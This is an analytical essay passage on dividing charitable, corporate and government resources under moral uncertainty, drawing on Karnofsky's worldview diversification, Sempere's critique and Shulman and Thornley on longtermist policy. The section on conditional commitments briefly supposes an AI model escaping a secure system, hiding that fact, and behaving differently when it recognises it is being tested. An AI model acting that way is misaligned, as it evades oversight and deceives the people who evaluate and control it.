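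Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, proposed a simpler method for large funders called worldview diversification, in which they put substantial resources behind each worldview they find highly plausible. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. These beliefs can concern facts and methods as well as values.

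His first argument relies on diminishing returns. Suppose one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others, and spending ten times as much on any of them does only twice as much good.

- All the money in the best one: 2 × 5 = 10.
- An equal share for each: 5 + (9 × 1) = 14.

Spreading the money across worldviews does more good unless the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others. Karnofsky accepts that if one worldview's opportunities were better by orders of magnitude, all the money should probably go to it.

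Diminishing returns can favour a mixture even under a single theory. In the logarithmic example, someone certain of theory A would still give the families about $5,000, but only because the formula makes the first dollar in any use infinitely valuable. With a more realistic curve, the same person could give them nothing. A mixture also loses its advantage if returns barely diminish, as Karnofsky thinks is true of cash transfers to the global poor, or if a project needs the whole $5 million to work.

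Another of Karnofsky's arguments doesn't require comparing how much good each worldview does. People with different values who don't yet know which of them will become rich might agree that whoever does will also fund the others' causes, up to the point where returns diminish. On Karnofsky's figures, the rich person loses half of what the money could have achieved for their own cause, while the others gain far more. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree to share the winnings. However, nobody has actually made such an agreement, and the argument doesn't settle how large each share should be.

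Open Philanthropy gave a further reason for separate "buckets" of money. Some people favour present needs because they distrust speculative calculations about the far future. If we respond by giving their view a probability and putting it into such a calculation, we have already assumed that their distrust is mistaken.

Open Philanthropy expected to put at least 50% of its money into buckets for the long-term future and about 10% into "straightforward charity". It called a simple equal split "blunt and unprincipled". Now named Coefficient Giving, the organisation lists four worldviews in *Worldview Diversification*: global health, catastrophic risk, scientific progress and animals. It generally divides money according to how credible it finds each one, and accepts that this will not maximise impact by any single standard.

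Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objects that dividing money into separate buckets may miss changes that are improvements under every worldview. Suppose a $2 million audit project would reduce both kinds of AI harm, and under each of two worldviews it is 60% as good per dollar as that worldview's best grant. Neither bucket's manager would fund the project alone. But if each paid $1 million, each would achieve as much good, by their own worldview, as $1.2 million spent on their best grant. The managers could make this deal if they talked. Sempere regards such trades as a patch on a deeper problem, since finding the best ones takes the kind of comparison that buckets were supposed to avoid.

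### Donors and researchers

The foundation is much smaller than the funders that use buckets. If returns depend on what everyone spends, its $5 million hardly changes those returns. Suppose the trustees give research and the families equal weight, and other donors spend $200 million on research and $300 million on legal help. An equal split of the combined $505 million would put $252.5 million into each. Research would reach only $205 million even with all of the foundation's money, so the foundation should give everything to research. If the other donors' figures were reversed, it should give everything to the families. Coefficient Giving also thinks that smaller donors can sensibly focus on one area.

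A researcher has even more reason to specialise, because skills don't transfer as easily as money. Suppose a lawyer can help 30 families a year or do one unit of useful safety research, and a programmer can help three families or do ten units. If each divides the year equally, they help 16.5 families and do 5.5 units of research. If the lawyer only helps families and the programmer only does research, they help 30 families and do ten units. A trustee who wants a balanced result shouldn't expect each person to divide their time evenly. The programmer can work on safety without thinking catastrophe matters more than injustice, as long as somebody else is helping the families.

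### A developer that has harmed people

A company that owes compensation has less freedom to divide its money between moral theories. Suppose its directors are only 50% sure that corrective justice is the right theory, and think the money would do more good in safety research. They must still pay the victims in full. The victims' claim doesn't depend on how confident the directors are in the theory, just as a borrower can't keep half of a loan because she has doubts about the morality of debt.

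The same goes for the duty not to expose people to unreasonable danger. Directors may be unsure which moral theory explains that duty, but the people at risk haven't agreed to let the company settle the question for them. The company can use moral uncertainty to guide how it spends its money only after it has met both obligations.

### What may a government impose?

A government has to deal with its own moral doubts and with its citizens' moral disagreements. *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* observes that separate fields study these two problems. One concerns how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is right. The other, public reason liberalism, concerns how laws can be justified to citizens who reason in good faith and still disagree. A donor giving away her own money can ignore the second problem, but a government cannot, because it spends other people's money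 and can force them to obey.

Shulman and Thornley argue that a democratic government should not adopt what they call a strong longtermist policy, which would treat the loss of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. Such a policy could lead a government to cut pensions and medical care, pay scientists large salaries to abandon slightly risky research, and build underground colonies whose residents are permanently cut off from the world. Most citizens would reject these measures. Shulman and Thornley see clear moral objections to imposing them anyway, and think the policy would not last.

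They would instead have governments fund whatever measures against catastrophe pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. They expect this to lower existential risk by almost as much, because the best measures pass the test and make the others less useful. In their example, an engineered virus has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and an early-warning system would halve the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the other removes only 0.25 more.

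This example shows why returns might diminish, but not how fast. A longtermist could also reply that with 10^14 future lives at stake, even 0.25 percentage points would be worth 250 billion lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley also give two better reasons to accept the limit, respect for other citizens and the benefits of cooperation. They fear that people who expect longtermists to impose extreme sacrifices once in power will keep them out of government altogether, leaving both present and future people worse off.

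Longtermists may still try to persuade their fellow citizens. Shulman and Thornley think a government should fund things that mainly help future generations, such as shelters from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, if its citizens are willing to pay for them. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year.

Citizens' willingness to pay is a weaker guide to present harms. The people wrongly accused by a faulty benefits system may be a small and unpopular minority, and most voters might not give $5 to help them. Willingness to pay can limit how much a government asks people to sacrifice for a moral cause they don't share, but the government still owes compensation to people it has harmed, regardless of what other citizens would pay.

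### Commitments that wait for evidence

People who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is may still agree on what to do if certain evidence appears. Suppose a law would halt the training of more powerful models if independent testers found that a model had escaped from a secure system and hidden the fact. The halt would cost $200 billion. A sceptic who thinks there is a 2% chance of such a finding expects the law to cost $4 billion. Someone who puts the chance at 50% expects it to cost $100 billion, but thinks a halt would be worth the price if testers did find this. Both could vote for the law, even though they would not agree to a halt today.

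The evidence that triggers the halt has to be specific enough that nobody can dispute it afterwards, and it has to arrive in time. A model that recognises when it is being tested might never produce that evidence.

People may also break the promise when keeping it means giving up a lot. Shulman and Thornley compare the longtermists' commitment to a case by Derek Parfit, in which a driver will rescue a stranded hitchhiker only if he believes she will pay him once they reach town. Once there, she has no selfish reason to pay. A company that has promised to stop training at a certain danger level is in a similar position, because it will reach that level just when its new model looks most valuable. A law, or money held by an independent body, is therefore more reliable than a promise.

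Conditional commitments can also protect people from present harms. A legislature could require an agency to suspend an automated system if appeals overturned more than 5% of its accusations. The rule should also cover accusations that nobody appeals, perhaps by checking a random sample, because the families in the most trouble may be the least able to appeal.

The trustees could commit $4 million now and hold back the other $1 million for a year. They might send the $1 million to research if an independent evaluation finds that a particular safety method works on advanced models, and to the families otherwise. The trustees should pay for urgent legal help out of the first $4 million.
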